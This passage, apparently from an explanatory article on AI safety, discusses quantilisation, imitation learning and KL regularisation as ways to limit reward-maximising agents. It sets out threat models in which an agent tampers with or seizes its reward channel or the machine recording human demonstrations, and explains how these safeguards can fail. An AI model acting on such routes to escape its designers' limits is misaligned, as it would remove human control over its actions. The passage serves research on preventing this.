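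For the boat in the lagoon, quantilisation seems to require giving up little score. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up 20% of its score could choose from many winning strategies. Tampering might bring far more reward than honest work, in which case the agent would have to give up more. But Everitt and colleagues suggest that tampering may be rare among the possible strategies, because it takes a deliberate sequence of actions.

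That is doubtful for an agent that can tamper in many ways. If it could write a 1 on any of a thousand sheets of paper, tampering could make up most of its high-reward options. The guarantee also assumes that the corrupt states are fixed in advance. Everitt and colleagues list corruption that the agent can influence, such as a delusion box, as an open problem. Farquhar and colleagues add that it is hard to know which threshold and which set of options to use.

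### Imitating a person, and staying close to an imitation

Designers can limit an AI to actions a person might take, since people hardly ever do what they fear most from an AI. The simplest design of this kind is an imitator, which predicts what a person would do in its situation and does that. It has no reward to explain, so the 2022 argument does not apply to it. No human has ever taken over the world, so a good imitator that tried to would be making an obvious prediction error. Cohen would ideally like everyone to use imitation and ignore his other suggestions.

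Inverse reinforcement learning does not offer this protection, because people's actions reach the agent as a record in a machine. The agent could suppose that people acted to achieve something in the world, or to make the machine record human-like actions. If it adopted the second hypothesis, it could take over the machine and keep entering such actions itself. Cohen thinks this hypothesis may start out less plausible than the corresponding one about reward.

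Pure imitation offers little beyond human ability, though a computer could do the same work faster and in larger amounts. Some people also doubt that it is safe, partly because of the possible subagents that Cohen and Hutter discuss. Cohen has not found the arguments that it is unsafe convincing.

To exceed human performance, designers could combine imitation with quantilisation. The agent would act like a person on an unusually good day, for example one better than 80% of their days. An agent that keeps only the best fraction f of a person's behaviour can make any course of action at most 1/f times as likely as it is for the person, which is a factor of 5 when f = 0.2. Even if f is one in a trillion, something the person would do with probability 10⁻²⁰ has a probability of at most 10⁻⁸.

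This works only if the agent knows exactly how likely a person is to do each thing, which a learned imitator does not. In a slightly new situation, a sensible predictor spreads some probability over actions it has no reason to expect but can't exclude. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a course of action that ends in control of the reward channel, although no person would ever take it. If it also earns the most reward, it fills the entire best trillionth, and the agent takes it with near certainty. Cohen concludes that once the imitator's uncertainty exceeds the strictness of the quantilisation, the agent is "really just optimizing".

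The same problem affects a more common method, *KL regularisation*, in which developers penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which for a language model is largely an imitation of human text. The penalty is usually a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's new probabilities differ from its old ones. If the model is certain to take an action that the starting model gave one chance in a million, that adds about 20 bits to the divergence, or only 0.02 bits per action when averaged over a thousand actions. Farquhar and colleagues likewise object that this distance has no direct connection with how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. In 2024, Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published a formal result on why staying close to a learned imitator may not be enough.

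Cohen thinks designers could avoid the problem with a different kind of imitator, one that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, even if the probabilities then add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it would ask for another demonstration. An action it could not exclude, but was not confident about, would get no probability, so no amount of selection for reward could make the imitator take it. The imitator would learn most where it was least sure, but people would have to be available to show it what to do whenever the situation was new.
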